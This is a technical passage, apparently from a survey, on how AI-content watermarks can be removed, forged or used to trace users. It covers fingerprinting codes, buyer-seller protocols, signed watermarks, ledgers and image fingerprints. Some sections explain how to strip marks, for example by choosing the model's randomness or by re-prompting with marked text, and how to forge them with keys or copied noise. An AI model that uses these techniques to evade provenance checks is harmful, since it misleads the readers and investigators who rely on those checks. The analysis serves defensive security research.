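Robustness theorems, however strong, don't apply to the output of an unmarked model, because they assume that the marking algorithm produced x. Zhao and colleagues point out that a scheme with a low false positive rate cannot be robust to a channel that ignores its input, and an unmarked model is in effect such a channel. In an image model, the signs of ordinary noise match any given codeword in about half of its positions. An image generated without the mark is therefore as far from the codeword, without any editing, as one that has reached the limit in Francati and colleagues' theorem.

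Users without the provider's help can sometimes get the same result, but at a much higher price. Christ and colleagues prove that a user who can specify how the model's answer begins can defeat any undetectable watermark, using one query per token to obtain text distributed almost exactly like the unmarked model's. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, they estimated that an 8,000-token answer would cost $960.36 this way, compared with $0.48 for an ordinary answer, the price at which a cooperating provider could supply the unmarked text.

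### Forgery by someone with the generation key

Anyone who holds the generation key can run the marking algorithm on content of their choosing, and the algorithm does not tie the key to the provider's own model. Christ and colleagues' construction works with any language model, and their detector uses only the text and the key. An insider could use the key with a different model to generate text that the provider's model would refuse to write, and the detector would attribute that text to the provider. The guarantee that the detector finds marks in sufficiently random output helps the forger, because it also applies to the forged text.

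Because a proof of unforgeability covers only attackers who lack the key, it can protect the provider from outsiders but cannot protect anyone else from the provider or any user it helps.

An insider cannot forge a mark on text that must be reproduced word for word. Suppose an insider wants an existing newspaper article to look like the model's output. Every bit of the article is already fixed, so p is 0 or 1 at every position and H is 0. Running the marking algorithm returns the same article with the same score. The insider can still make a marked article with the same message in different words.

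This limit applies to more than one design. Christ and colleagues prove that if a watermark marks a noticeable share of answers with at most t bits of entropy, an attacker can detect it using a number of queries that grows exponentially with t. When t is small, an attacker can feasibly make that many queries, so an undetectable watermark has to leave nearly fixed answers unmarked. A provider that has not yet settled on a key could still search for one that flags the article, although anyone who had recorded the key in advance could expose this.

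Because of the same limit, a user who wants to remove the watermark doesn't need the provider's help. If the user asks for the exact wording of a statute, an honest provider's answer won't contain an undetectable mark either.

### Which guarantees fail with each kind of help

A provider can help a user without going as far as switching off the watermark. The table lists five kinds of help, roughly from least to most.

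| What the provider gives the user | What fails | What can still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited use of the detector | Undetectability, and robustness proofs that assume edits made without knowledge of the key | Output quality, and a low false positive rate for content made without the detector's help |
| The detection key | The same, and unforgeability too in many schemes | The same |
| The generation key | Unforgeability | Undetectability, if the code lets the provider publish this key |
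| Choice of the model's randomness | The premise of robustness, because the output need not contain a codeword | A low false positive rate |
| An answer with the mark switched off | The premise of robustness, because the marking algorithm never ran | A low false positive rate, which now protects the user |

Some providers might publish the detection key. Christ and colleagues note that this would let everyone run the detector and so end undetectability, but the text would remain as good as before for any purpose unrelated to the key. The harm depends on the scheme. In Christ and Gunn's parity-check code, the detection key specifies exactly which strings pass, so its holder can construct strings that pass. Someone with only the generation key can also forge marks but cannot tell whether a given text carries one.

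The subtlest way for the provider to help is to let the user choose the randomness. In Christ and Gunn's method for text, replacing the codeword with ordinary coin flips gives exactly the output distribution of the unmarked model. If the user supplies those coin flips, the provider's software can run the rest of the procedure as designed and still produce unmarked text. An image service that let users set the starting noise would have the same gap, but the option would look like a convenience, perhaps for recreating an earlier picture.

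The provider can help the user most effectively without leaking any secrets. It can switch off the watermark for a user who wants it removed, or watermark the content itself for a user who wants to forge the mark. Neither method exposes the keys, so measures against key theft, such as locked-down hardware, would not prevent this help. The provider also has good reason to prefer these methods, because a user with a copy of the key could keep using it or share it.

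### Assumptions that another design could change

The removal argument depends on who placed the mark, because it works only when the party answering the user can choose between M and Watermark. If a developer had already built the mark into the model's weights, a company that only served the model would have no separate marking step to skip, though it might still try to damage the mark. A developer willing to cooperate with the user would still pose the same threat.

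The bound of ε also applies only to tests that use the content x alone, so an honest provider that wants to prove it marked an answer must supply more than x, such as a cryptographic proof that the marking algorithm ran. A platform could then refuse AI-generated images without such a proof. This works only where people expect content to come with evidence. A student who passes off an unmarked essay as her own would not submit a proof, and nobody asks human authors for one.

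The last assumption is that the provider controls the whole generating process. If an independent party supplied the codewords and could check that the model had used them, the provider could not substitute ordinary randomness undetected in the service being checked. But it could run a second copy of the model elsewhere, without a watermark or supervision. The false positive bound would also apply to that copy's answers, so catching the provider would require knowing where the weights were running.

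## Tracing copies to users: colluding buyers, dishonest sellers and the third party between them

If a provider puts a different mark in each user's output, the mark can identify who requested a scam message or a leaked document. Researchers first developed this method for sellers of films and software, and they found two problems that also apply to AI providers. Customers can combine their copies to blur the marks, and a dishonest seller can plant a customer's mark on a copy that the customer never leaked.

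### Fingerprinting codes

A film distributor that sends copies to reviewers before the release can trace leaks by cutting the film into segments, making two nearly identical versions of each segment, and giving every reviewer a different sequence of versions. If the versions are labelled 0 and 1, each copy contains a string of bits, called a codeword, that identifies the reviewer who received it. But Boneh and Shaw point out in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data* that customers can compare their copies and alter the places where they differ to mask their identities.

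Defences rely on the marking assumption, which holds that colluders can change the mark only where their copies differ. If every member of the group has version 1 of a segment, they have no way to tell that it carries a mark, and the leaked copy will contain version 1 too. For a coalition C, the strings they can produce form the feasible set:

F(C) = { y : at every position i, y has the same bit as the codeword of at least one member of C }

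A fingerprinting code consists of a set of codewords and a tracing algorithm. Given any string in the feasible set, the algorithm must identify at least one colluder and no innocent user, except with a small probability. It can't always identify every colluder, because the group can leak one member's copy unchanged.

Boneh and Shaw's codewords grow with the fourth power of the number of colluders. Tardos reduced this to the square in *Optimal probabilistic fingerprint codes*. Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos’ Fingerprinting Scheme*, set out how his code works:

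1. For each position, the seller draws a secret bias p, usually close to 0 or close to 1.
2. Each user gets a 1 at that position with probability p, and a 0 otherwise.
3. When a copy leaks, the seller scores every user, looking only at positions where the leaked copy has a 1. A user who also has a 1 there gains √((1 − p)/p) points. A user who has a 0 loses √(p/(1 − p)).
4. The seller accuses every user whose score exceeds a threshold.

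With p = 0.1, a matching 1 adds 3 points and a mismatch subtracts a third of a point, because sharing a rare version with the leaked copy is strong evidence. An innocent user's gains and losses cancel out on average, but colluders score higher. Where they all have a 1, the leaked copy must also have a 1 under the marking assumption, so they all gain. Where they all have a 0, so does the leaked copy, and they avoid the losses an innocent user would have had at such positions. They can choose freely only where their copies differ, and they cannot choose well enough to cancel the gains because they do not know the biases.

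Tardos's codewords have length

m = 100 · c² · k, where k = ln(1/ε), rounded up

Here c is the largest coalition the code must withstand, and ε is the chance of accusing one particular innocent user. Suppose a seller has a million users, wants protection against ten colluders, and accepts a one in 1,000 chance of accusing anyone innocent. Spread over a million users, that makes ε one in a billion. The natural logarithm of 1/ε is 20.7, which rounds up to k = 21, so each codeword needs 100 · 100 · 21 = 210,000 bits. A thousand times as many users would raise this only to 280,000 bits, but twice as many colluders would raise it to 840,000.

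The square arises because colluders share the blame. Their combined score grows in proportion to m, so each of the c members gets about m/c of it. An innocent user's score also drifts by chance, typically by up to √m. For the guilty scores to stand out, m/c has to be several times √m, so m has to be several times c². According to Blayer and Tassa, Tardos's length is optimal up to a constant factor when ε is small enough. They proved that codewords about a quarter as long are enough, and in simulations they shortened them at least sixteenfold, which would reduce the example to about 13,000 bits. They also argue that a seller can tolerate missing colluders fairly often, because pirates tend to reoffend, but that accusing an innocent customer is much worse.

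### A watermark that survives collusion between users

In *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach apply fingerprinting codes to language models. Users of a chatbot don't all receive the same film, so the codeword can't sit in fixed segments. Cohen and colleagues instead start from an ordinary watermark, which shows only whether a text is marked, and use it with many keys. Their scheme has four algorithms:

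- **KeyGen** creates a codeword of L bits for each user and a key for tracing. It also creates two watermark keys for every position in the codeword, one that stands for 0 and one that stands for 1.
- **Wat** takes a user and a prompt, and writes the answer in blocks. A block is a stretch of text with enough entropy to hold a detectable mark. For each block, Wat picks a random position in that user's codeword and marks the block with the key for the bit it finds there.
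- **Detect** tests a text against all the watermark keys and reports a mark if any of them matches.
- **Trace** uses the matching keys to recover as much of a codeword as it can, leaves the other positions blank, and runs the tracing algorithm of the fingerprinting code on the result.

Detection is fast because the number of keys grows with codeword length, which grows only logarithmically with the number of users. Tracing a coalition takes longer because Trace has to compare the recovered bits with each user's codeword.

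In this scheme, the marking assumption follows from the secrecy of the keys, whereas in the film trade it is a guess about what pirates can notice. If every colluder has a 0 at the same position, none of the text they received was marked with the key for a 1 there, and they can't produce text that matches a key they have never seen in use.

The security claim takes the form of a game. KeyGen runs honestly. An attacker then controls a coalition C of at most c users, sends any number of prompts in their names, adapts each prompt to the earlier answers, and finally produces a text. Trace returns a set S of accused users. The attacker wins if the text contains enough of the marked material and yet

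S is empty, or S contains somebody outside C

For Cohen and colleagues, "enough" means that the text contains passages approximating at least k different blocks from the coalition's answers, in any order and with any amount of other writing in between. The underlying watermark determines what counts as an approximation. They prove the result for the undetectable watermark of Christ and colleagues, where each block must survive word for word.

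The required k follows from a calculation about throwing balls into bins. Every surviving block reveals one randomly chosen bit of the codeword, and k has to be large enough to cover all L positions:

k = L · (ln L + λ), with a failure probability of at most e^−λ

If nobody colludes, a 20-bit number is enough to tell a million users apart. With λ = 7, which keeps the failure probability below one in 1,000, the formula then gives about 200 blocks. For ten colluders, Tardos's codewords are 210,000 bits long, and the formula gives about 4 million blocks. Even if each block were no longer than a sentence, that much text would fill hundreds of books. Cohen and colleagues show that codes designed to cope with missing bits need fewer blocks asymptotically, though the best-known code of that kind has very large constants. The theorem therefore shows that a provider can trace colluding users in principle,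 but it offers little help with a text as short as one forged legal brief.

The same paper shows a weakness in earlier definitions of robustness, which covered only one answer to one prompt. Any watermark that meets such a definition will still meet it if the model is changed to leave out the mark whenever the prompt already contains marked text. A user can then get unmarked text by pasting one answer back in as the next prompt. A provider that wanted to help certain users could secretly add this exception, and testing single answers to ordinary prompts would not reveal it.

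Cohen and colleagues' definition closes this gap when the attackers are users, but it assumes an honest provider that generates the keys, attaches the right name to each prompt and runs Trace. If the provider answers Alice's prompt under Bob's name, the text carries Bob's codeword and Trace accuses Bob. If it answers with the mark switched off, the text contains no marked blocks and the theorem does not apply, for the reason given in the previous section. Counting the provider as one more colluder would not repair the proof, because the limit c restricts how many codewords a coalition has, and the provider has all of them, along with the keys for bits that no colluder's codeword contains.

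### How much text it takes to name somebody

The 200 blocks in the example reflect one particular construction. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, ask how little text any method could manage with. For watermarks that leave the distribution of the model's output unchanged, they prove that attributing an unedited text to one of N users takes about

(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / h tokens

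where h is the average entropy per token and each innocent user faces a chance of at most δ/N of being accused. With a million users and δ at one in 1,000, the top line is 20.7, the same logarithm as in Tardos's formula. If each token carries half a unit of entropy on this scale, which is about 0.7 bits, attribution becomes possible at around 42 tokens.

The tracing rule behind this result identifies a user only when the chance of an innocent user's key matching the text by accident is below δ/N. That chance equals the probability that the unmarked model would have written exactly that text, so predictable text must be longer before it can be traced.

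Li and colleagues also identify a range of text lengths at which a green-list watermark proves that a machine wrote the text, but every method of naming the user almost certainly fails. Cohen and colleagues' scheme has a similar gap, because Detect needs one block and Trace needs many. An investigator could be sure that a short threatening message came from a certain provider's model and still need the provider's records to find out who requested it.

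The figure of 42 tokens is for unedited text, and Li and colleagues leave open how many tokens attribution needs after editing. Their protection for innocent users, like false positive rates, depends on the provider having drawn its keys honestly.

### When the seller is the suspect

A seller who marks each copy knows every buyer's mark, so the seller can make another copy with a buyer's mark and leak it. Choi, Sakurai and Park (2003), in *Does It Need Trusted Third Party?*, point out that a seller might do this to claim money for piracy that never took place. This also lets a guilty buyer blame the seller for a leak, and a court that sees only the leaked copy cannot tell which of them is lying. Memon and Wong (2001), in *A buyer-seller watermarking protocol*, set out to deal with the buyer's defence.

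The difficulty is known as the customer's rights problem. Qian and Nahrstedt wrote about customers' rights in 1998, but Choi and colleagues class the 1998 scheme among those in which the owner knows the buyer's mark. Pfitzmann and Schunter had proposed asymmetric fingerprinting in 1996, in which only the buyer obtains the exact marked copy. If that copy turns up in public, the seller can't have made it. *Anonymous Buyer-Seller Watermarking Protocol with Additive Homomorphism* (2008) names the two properties such a scheme should have: non-framing, which means that nobody can accuse an honest buyer, and non-repudiation, which means that a guilty buyer cannot deny responsibility.

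Memon and Wong's protocol brings in a third party, the watermark certification authority, and uses an encryption method that allows people to combine encrypted values without decrypting them. X is the original content, E is encryption with the buyer's public key, and ⊕ stands for inserting a mark:

1. The authority generates a random mark W, encrypts it as E(W), signs the result and sends it to the buyer.
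2. The buyer passes E(W) and the signature to the seller, who checks the signature. The seller now knows that the mark is valid but can't read it.
3. The seller inserts a mark of its own, V, into the content. V will later show which sale a leaked copy came from.
4. The seller shuffles the elements of E(W) with a secret permutation σ. Since each element has its own encryption, this produces E(σ(W)).
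5. The seller encrypts the content and inserts the shuffled mark while both are encrypted:

   E(X ⊕ V) ⊕ E(σ(W)) = E(X ⊕ V ⊕ σ(W))

6. The buyer decrypts the result and has a copy that nobody else has seen.

The buyer can learn W but doesn't know σ, so she can't remove the mark. The seller knows σ but neither W nor the finished copy, so it can't make a duplicate. When a pirated copy appears, the seller uses V to look up the sale and takes the case to a judge. The buyer reveals W, and the judge confirms that it matches the encrypted version on file, then looks for σ(W) in the pirated copy.

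### Which parties must not cooperate

This protection depends on no single party knowing both W and σ. According to Choi and colleagues, Memon and Wong's protocol is safe only if the authority is not malicious and is "memoryless", meaning that it forgets each mark after issuing it. An authority that remembers W can reveal it to the seller, who already knows X, V and σ and can then rebuild the buyer's copy exactly. This possibility also hurts honest sellers, because a guilty buyer can always claim that the seller and the authority colluded.

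Choi and colleagues add that the authority must not collude with a buyer, but they don't describe what the two would do. The authority could, for example, sign a blank mark. The seller can't see inside the encryption, so it would insert nothing without knowing it. The copy would then carry only V, which the seller could have put there itself.

Some later protocols added more trusted parties, which created more combinations of parties that could collude. To keep buyers anonymous until somebody accuses them, Ju and Kim's protocol has each buyer deposit a private key, encrypted so that only the judge can open it. Choi and colleagues show that a seller who intercepts this deposit can pass it to a dishonest judge along with the buyer's encrypted copy, and the judge can decrypt both. *Watermarking protocol of secure verification* notes that a malicious arbitrator can also act alone, by learning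 the mark during a dispute, removing it from the pirated copy and selling clean copies.

| Who cooperates | What they could do | What the protocols do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Seller and certification authority | Rebuild the buyer's copy, leak it and accuse the buyer | Memon and Wong assume that it doesn't happen; Choi and colleagues try to hide the mark from the authority |
| Buyer and certification authority | Supply an encrypted mark that leaves no usable evidence | Memon and Wong assume that it doesn't happen |
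| Seller and judge, in Ju and Kim's protocol | Decrypt the buyer's copy | Choi and colleagues keep the judge out until there is a dispute |
| Buyer and seller | Remove both marks, or pass on the unmarked original | Nothing, because the mark is there to protect the seller |

The last row matters most for AI watermarks. The buyer knows W and the seller knows everything else, so together they can remove every trace. Designers of these protocols had no reason to prevent this, because a seller who helps a buyer pirate the seller's own film harms only itself.

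Choi and colleagues tried to do without a trusted third party by borrowing a method for dealing cards fairly at a distance. The authority prepares several marks, encrypts each for the buyer, signs them, and adds a further layer of its own encryption to each. The buyer picks one unseen, adds a layer of their own and sends it back. The authority removes its layer and returns the mark, still hidden under the buyer's. This works because the layers can be added and removed in any order. The authority does not know which mark the buyer took, and with 100 marks on offer it has a one per cent chance of guessing correctly.

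However, the protocol as printed seems to stop the authority from learning the buyer's mark by itself but not with the seller's help, which was the attack it was supposed to prevent. In the next step, the buyer gives the seller the encrypted mark and its signature, both made by the authority. A conspiring seller could send them back to the authority, which could look up the matching W if it had kept its list. The buyer can't disguise the encrypted mark first, because the signature would no longer match.

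Other designers have combined protection against dishonest sellers with Tardos's protection against colluding buyers. *Communication optimal Tardos based asymmetric fingerprinting* does this with oblivious transfer, a procedure in which a sender offers several items and the receiver obtains one without the sender finding out which. Its main achievement is that the total amount of data sent is only slightly larger than the file itself, which matters for large files such as films.

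### A seller that writes the content itself

Memon and Wong's seller inserts the mark into a finished film, under encryption. A text watermark has to be added during generation, because the model needs to read each token to choose the next. Hiding the marked text from the provider would therefore require running the whole model on encrypted data. An image provider has an easier task, because it could generate the picture as usual and then insert an encrypted mark, without ever seeing the exact file the user receives.

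Even for images, the protection against framing might not last. Film buyers are supposed to keep their copies private, but people who generate pictures often publish them. If the mark is simply added to the content, the provider, which still has X and V, could subtract both from a published picture to obtain σ(W), then insert σ(W) into a picture the user never requested. Designers of buyer-seller protocols have addressed a version of this problem by having the buyer sign the mark together with the purchase order, which ties the mark to one sale. An AI provider would need a similar signed record for every request.

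The protocols do not protect against removal, because the seller has the unmarked original throughout. They do offer a way to divide knowledge between parties. If an outside party issued the marks, a provider could not decide alone whose mark went into a picture, and an accused user would have some evidence beyond the provider's word. This would help users who fear their provider, but not a teacher or a newspaper that fears the provider and the user are working together.

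### The provider as a threat to its own users

Current text watermarks give users none of this protection. A provider that assigns each account its own key can frame a user by generating a text with that user's key. It can also frame her for an existing text by editing the table that links keys to accounts. The accused user has little evidence to defend herself with, and can't even check which key marked her own past answers. Records that the provider can't secretly change would help, and the section on ledgers examines them.

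Per-account keys also make it possible to track people. Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026), in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*, tested this with nine text watermarks and three image watermarks, none of which encodes an identity. They set up as many as 16 accounts, each with its own key, and used the same pool of prompts for all of them so that the subject matter would not reveal which account produced an output.

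They first considered an observer with access to the detectors and to the list of which key belongs to whom, such as the provider or a government agency that obtained access for one investigation and kept it. The observer tests a text against every key and picks the highest score. With 16 accounts, this identified the right account for at least 96 per cent of outputs under every watermark. At the thresholds used, each key falsely matched about one per cent of other accounts' texts. With a million keys, an unrelated text would match about 10,000, so a large service would need much stricter thresholds and longer texts, as Li and colleagues' formula implies.

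They then considered an outsider with no keys and no detector, who collects outputs that people have published under their own names and trains a classifier to recognise each account. The results for 16 accounts, where guessing would be right 6.25 per cent of the time, were:

| | Correct account identified |
|---|---|
| Green-list text, smallest training set | 11.3% |
| Green-list text, 4,000 labelled outputs per account | 73.0% |
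| Tree-Ring images, 4,000 labelled outputs per account | 91.0% |
| No watermark, or one key for everybody | Close to guessing |

The last row shows that the classifier was detecting the keys rather than some other difference between the accounts. The conditions favoured the observer, though. Few people have published 4,000 outputs under their own name. The green lists depended on only one preceding token, which makes them easier to learn. The Tree-Ring accounts differed in the shape and size of the hidden pattern as well as in the secret seed. Aremu and colleagues also didn't test edited outputs.

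In one further test, the classifier had to distinguish a single target account from 15 others. It found all 100 of the target's texts and wrongly flagged 48 of the other 1,500, or 3.2 per cent. This error rate makes the classifier less useful when the target's texts are rare. If one document in 1,000 is the target's, a search through 100,000 documents would flag all 100 of the target's along with about 3,200 by other people.

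Providers already log who requests what. Aremu and colleagues argue that a watermark is still useful because it travels with the text, while the logs stay with the provider. Anyone with access to the detector can use it on anonymous posts elsewhere without asking for the logs again.

Undetectable watermarks should stop an outsider from recognising accounts by their marks. Aremu and colleagues expect them to weaken this kind of identification but have not tested it. Cohen and colleagues' definition of undetectability supports that expectation. It lets an attacker send prompts in every user's name, and the answers must still be indistinguishable from those of a model that ignores who is asking. A classifier that could tell accounts apart by their marks would violate this requirement. The definition does not protect against people who have the keys.

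Aremu and colleagues suggest countering them by sharing one key among many accounts, replacing keys regularly and restricting access to the detector. Replacing keys works only if the observer can't link an account's old key to its new one, so it doesn't work against the provider, who can. Sharing a key prevents the provider from identifying an account from the mark, but it also prevents an investigator with a good reason from doing so.

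## Signed watermarks and generation ledgers: who can still forge

In most of the schemes described so far, anyone who can check for a mark can also make one. A digital signature separates the two abilities, because signing requires a secret key but anyone can check the signature with a public key. *Publicly Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to hide such a signature in the text itself. One reason for doing this is to avoid a conflict of interest. If a company is accused in court of generating a text, it makes little sense to ask that company whether the text carries its mark.

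### A signature hidden in the text

The later journal version, *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, works as follows:

1. The model writes a short opening block as usual. The provider computes a hash of the block, which is a short digital fingerprint, and signs it.
2. The provider adds some redundancy to the signature, so that a few wrong bits do no harm. It then masks the result with a second hash of the opening block, which makes the bits look random.
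3. The model writes another block. If the hash of this block gives the first bit of the masked signature, the block stays. Otherwise the model discards it and tries again, which takes two attempts on average. The procedure repeats for every further bit.
4. To check a text, anyone with the public key tries each position as a possible start, recomputes the hashes, reads off the bits and verifies the signature.

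Step 3 works only if the model has alternatives to choose from. Fairoze and colleagues assume that every block has at least α bits of min-entropy, meaning that no version of the block has a probability above 2^−α. With α = 10, for example, the most likely version has a probability of at most 1 in 1,024. The redundancy lets the provider give up on a few bits (at most two in the experiments) where the text is too predictable.

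The signature took up 328 bits, or 360 with the redundancy. Embedding one signature required about 1,000 tokens of text with 16-character blocks and about 2,000 with 32-character blocks, while the green-list watermark could work with 200. The researchers also had to stop the model from ending its answer before the signature was complete, so the method doesn't suit questions that need only a short answer.

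Editing can also break the mark easily. Each block's hash depends on the blocks before it, so changing one word early in the signature flips about half of the bits that follow. The proof guarantees detection only if the text keeps an unedited stretch twice as long as a signed passage, because a stretch of that length must contain a complete signature. At the shorter setting, this is about 2,000 consecutive tokens.

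Public checking lets a journalist with an ordinary account see whether the answers she gets are signed, but not whether the answers given to a favoured user are.

The 2023 version also suggests that a company could refute accusations by pointing out that a text lacks its signature. This defence fails if the company is willing to omit signatures, because it could generate unsigned harmful text for an ally and later cite the missing signature as proof of innocence.

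### The unforgeability game

The formal definition describes a game between an attacker and an honest provider:

1. The provider generates a secret key sk and a public key pk.
2. The attacker receives pk and asks for as many marked answers t₁, t₂, … as they like.
3. The attacker produces a text t*.

The attacker wins if

Detect(pk, t*) = true, and t* shares no run of δ tokens with any of t₁, t₂, …

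A scheme is unforgeable if every efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of winning. To win against the signed watermark, an attacker would have to break its signature scheme, because a winning text must contain a valid signature on an opening block that the provider never signed.

The strength of this guarantee depends on δ, which in the theorem is the length of one block, or 16 or 32 characters in the implementation. The signature covers only the opening block, so the theorem doesn't rule out a forgery that keeps 16 characters of a genuine answer and replaces everything after them. The 2023 version acknowledges an attack of this kind and makes it harder by having each hash depend on earlier blocks. A dishonest provider can still blame a text it signed on an outsider who reused the start of a genuine answer.

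A stricter definition would count any text as a forgery unless the provider had produced it word for word, but this conflicts with robustness. If somebody changes one word of a genuine answer t to get t′, robustness requires Detect(t′) to be true almost always, while strict unforgeability requires it to be true almost never.

Under Zhao and colleagues' separate tests for detection and attribution, t′ passes the detection test but fails the attribution test, so a reader learns that the model was involved but can't hold it responsible for the wording. The drawback is that correcting a typo also makes a text fail the attribution test.

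### Signatures that tolerate edits

Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, take a different route. They count a text as a forgery only if it is far from everything the marked model wrote. Their definition uses a rule Φ that decides whether a text ζ is close to some passage of an answer y. For every efficient attacker who produces a text ζ, the following must hold except with negligible probability:

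Ver(vk, ζ) = 1 ⟺ the attacker received some answer y with Φ(ζ, y) = 1

Here vk is the verification key. The right-to-left direction of the statement is robustness, meaning that every text close to a marked answer passes verification. The left-to-right direction is unforgeability, meaning that no other text passes. The attacker may hold vk in the public version and may query the verifier in the secret version.

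The stronger definition also protects someone who reads a chatbot's marked answer before writing her own text. The ordinary false positive rate leaves her out because she has seen the answer. Under the stronger definition, her text still fails to verify as long as it is far from that answer.

An ordinary hash changes completely when one bit of the input changes, so an ordinary signature fails after any edit. Lin and colleagues instead use property-preserving hashes, which shorten a text but still let a verifier tell from the hashes whether two texts were close. A signature on such a hash can authenticate a slightly edited text. The signature must also survive the editing, so the construction needs a robust way to hide a message in generated text, which existing watermarks already provide.

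The construction handles substitutions, which replace some bits and leave the rest in position. Its guarantee doesn't cover inserting or deleting words, which is common in ordinary editing and shifts everything that follows. The proofs also assume that the underlying signatures and hashes are secure.

Another algorithm recovers the source of a text that is close to a marked answer. It returns a list containing a passage of the original almost as long as the text, and everything on the list is guaranteed to come from an answer that the attacker approximately copied. If someone replaces "safe" with "fatal" in a chatbot's advice about a medicine, the edited advice may still verify, but a reader can recover the original and see what changed. A teacher could likewise recover the passage that a student adapted.

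These schemes all attribute text to the holder of a key. If an insider runs the marking algorithm on another model's output, the result counts as a "marked answer" under the definition. The forged text passes verification, and the recovery algorithm returns the insider's version as the original.

### A ledger as the ground truth

If verification can only ever lead back to a key, a record of what the model actually wrote might settle more disputes. Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, start from such a record. Their ledger is an append-only list of every prompt and response:

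Π = ((x₁, u₁), (x₂, u₂), …)

An attribution rule R then decides, from the ledger alone, whether a text ζ belongs to the provider. If R accepted every passage that appears in a response, a user could tell the model to copy out a page of *The Hobbit*, and the page would count as the provider's. Song and Shahabi therefore require R to reject text that somebody could have fixed in advance. In practice, R should rarely accept a passage that the model was very likely to write after the prompt. R can also use a closeness test like Φ to accept texts close to a recorded passage.

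A watermark is faithful to the ledger if its verifier gives the same answer as the rule without looking at the ledger:

Pr[ Ver(ζ) ≠ R(ζ) ] ≤ negl(λ)

The condition must hold for any text that an efficient attacker can find by querying the marked model and the verifier. This definition combines two requirements that most papers state separately. Ver must not accept a text that R rejects, which would be a false positive, or reject a text that R accepts, which would be a missed detection.

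The strongest pseudorandom codes meet this definition for an idealized language model that outputs random bits. For real language models, the corresponding watermark is undetectable and robust, but it is not faithful because an attacker with ordinary access can still cause false positives.

Song and Shahabi don't expect providers to keep the ledger. It would contain private conversations, which creates legal risk, and some business customers pay for a service that stores nothing. If the public could consult it, the provider would also have to update and share it continuously. A watermark key fixed at the start is supposed to replace the whole record.

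By definition, the ledger is complete. In a real service the provider would write it, and could leave out a real exchange or add an invented one. Comparing the ledger with the watermark exposes only some of these lies:

| What the provider does | Ledger | Verifier | What an auditor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a user without a mark or an entry | No match | No mark | Agreement |
| Marks an answer but omits the entry | No match | Mark | A conflict, which the provider can blame on a forger |
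| Adds an entry for text the model never wrote, without marking it | Match | No mark | A conflict, which the provider can blame on editing |
| Adds the entry and marks the text | Match | Mark | Agreement |

The first and last rows are removal and forgery with the provider's help, and both look honest. The rule about predictable text doesn't help, because it measures only how likely a response was, not whether the conversation took place.

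A ledger is more useful when the provider can't rewrite it. At the end of each day, the provider could publish a digest computed from every entry so far. If it later inserted an entry into January's records, the ledger would no longer match the published digests. This would protect a user if the provider tried in March to frame her for a text from January. It would not stop the provider from inventing an entry today for use next month. Requiring the user's digital signature on every request would address that, because an accused user could demand to see a request she had signed.

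These measures suit a user who distrusts the provider. A user who cooperates with the provider will sign whatever is needed or accept having no ledger entry. The provider also has to keep the conversations if it wants to show later what a digest covered, and keeping them brings back the privacy problem.

### Images that carry a fingerprint of their content

The image watermarks described earlier set the signs of the starting noise, and an outsider with one marked image and a suitable image model can forge a mark by transferring those signs to other content. In the tests reported in *Reject and Report*, the detectors for two such watermarks accepted 92 to 97 per cent of newly generated forgeries when the forger used the owner's own model. Checking for several keys at once, as in randomised key selection, doesn't help, because a copied mark contains only one key.

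The paper's own scheme, Tripwire-WM, uses the sizes of the noise values, which the watermark had left free:

1. The model generates a draft image from noise with the chosen signs.
2. A secret neural network reduces the draft to a 128-bit fingerprint of its content.
3. The provider writes the fingerprint into the sizes, by exchanging small values for large ones and the reverse at selected positions. The overall distribution of the noise stays the same, so the mark remains undetectable.
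4. The model generates the final image from this noise.

A forger who copies the mark onto another picture also copies the fingerprint, which doesn't match the new picture. The checker compares the fingerprint with the picture and returns one of four verdicts. "Watermarked" means the mark is present and its fingerprint matches the content, "unwatermarked" means there is no mark, "forged" means the mark belongs to different content, and "unverified" means the image is too degraded for the fingerprint to be read. Blurring or compressing an image doesn't count as forgery.

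The table shows results for forgers who had the owner's image model but neither the watermark key nor the fingerprint network:

| | Accepted as watermarked | Flagged as forged |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine images | 99.0–99.6% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Genuine images after blurring, compression and similar processing | At least 85.5% | At most 1.0% |
| New images with a copied mark, source images from everyday captions | 1.4–1.8% | 93.9–94.3% |
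| The same, source images from a collection of Stable Diffusion prompts | 11.3–13.4% | 78.3–81.9% |
| Existing photographs with a copied mark | 0% | 100% |

The last row is less certain than it looks because it rests on 100 forgeries for each combination of watermark and image collection. In the row above it, most of the failures involved forgeries that resembled the source image. Tripwire-WM accepted 4 per cent of forgeries when the two prompts had little in common, but about a quarter when they were most alike. The fingerprint can distinguish a dog from a cat but not one dog from another. This is a serious gap for political fakes, since a forgery that replaces one person with another in the same scene would probably pass.

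A provider that forges for a user can run the normal procedure. The fingerprint then fits the content, and the verdict is "watermarked".

The provider could also give the user only the fingerprint network, and still truthfully say that its watermark key was safe. When attackers had the network but not the key, the checker accepted 82.6 per cent of their forgeries. An additional check, which compares the fingerprint before and after lightly cleaning the image, stopped all of these forgeries, but nobody has tested it against attackers who know about it.

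The "forged" verdict is more useful to an honest provider whose customer is the forger. The mark contains a serial number, so the provider can trace an alert to the image that the forger copied from and, if it keeps records, to the account that requested that image. But if an accomplice at the provider receives the alerts, they can ignore them.

### Detection keys with limited powers

A provider may want to let others check for a mark without giving them a general-purpose detector. In *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models*, Huang, Raffel and colleagues (2026) give the example of an academic conference where each area chair should be able to test only the submissions in her own field.

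In this scheme, a classifier assigns each output an attribute, such as "medicine". The provider has a master key, from which it can derive a separate watermark key for any attribute. The provider generates a draft, classifies it, derives the matching key and generates the final answer watermarked with that key. The holder of a detection key for medicine can derive only the medical watermark key, and so cannot distinguish a watermarked text about sport from an unmarked one.

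The prototype, built on a small open language model, did not fully separate five subjects. Detection keys found the mark in 86 to 98 per cent of texts on their own subject, but also wrongly reported it in 14 to 33 per cent of texts on other subjects. Huang and colleagues attribute these errors to the false positive rate of the pseudorandom code they used. With errors this frequent, a detection result is not enough to accuse anyone. Generating 400 tokens took 10.5 seconds with the watermark and 5.6 seconds without it.

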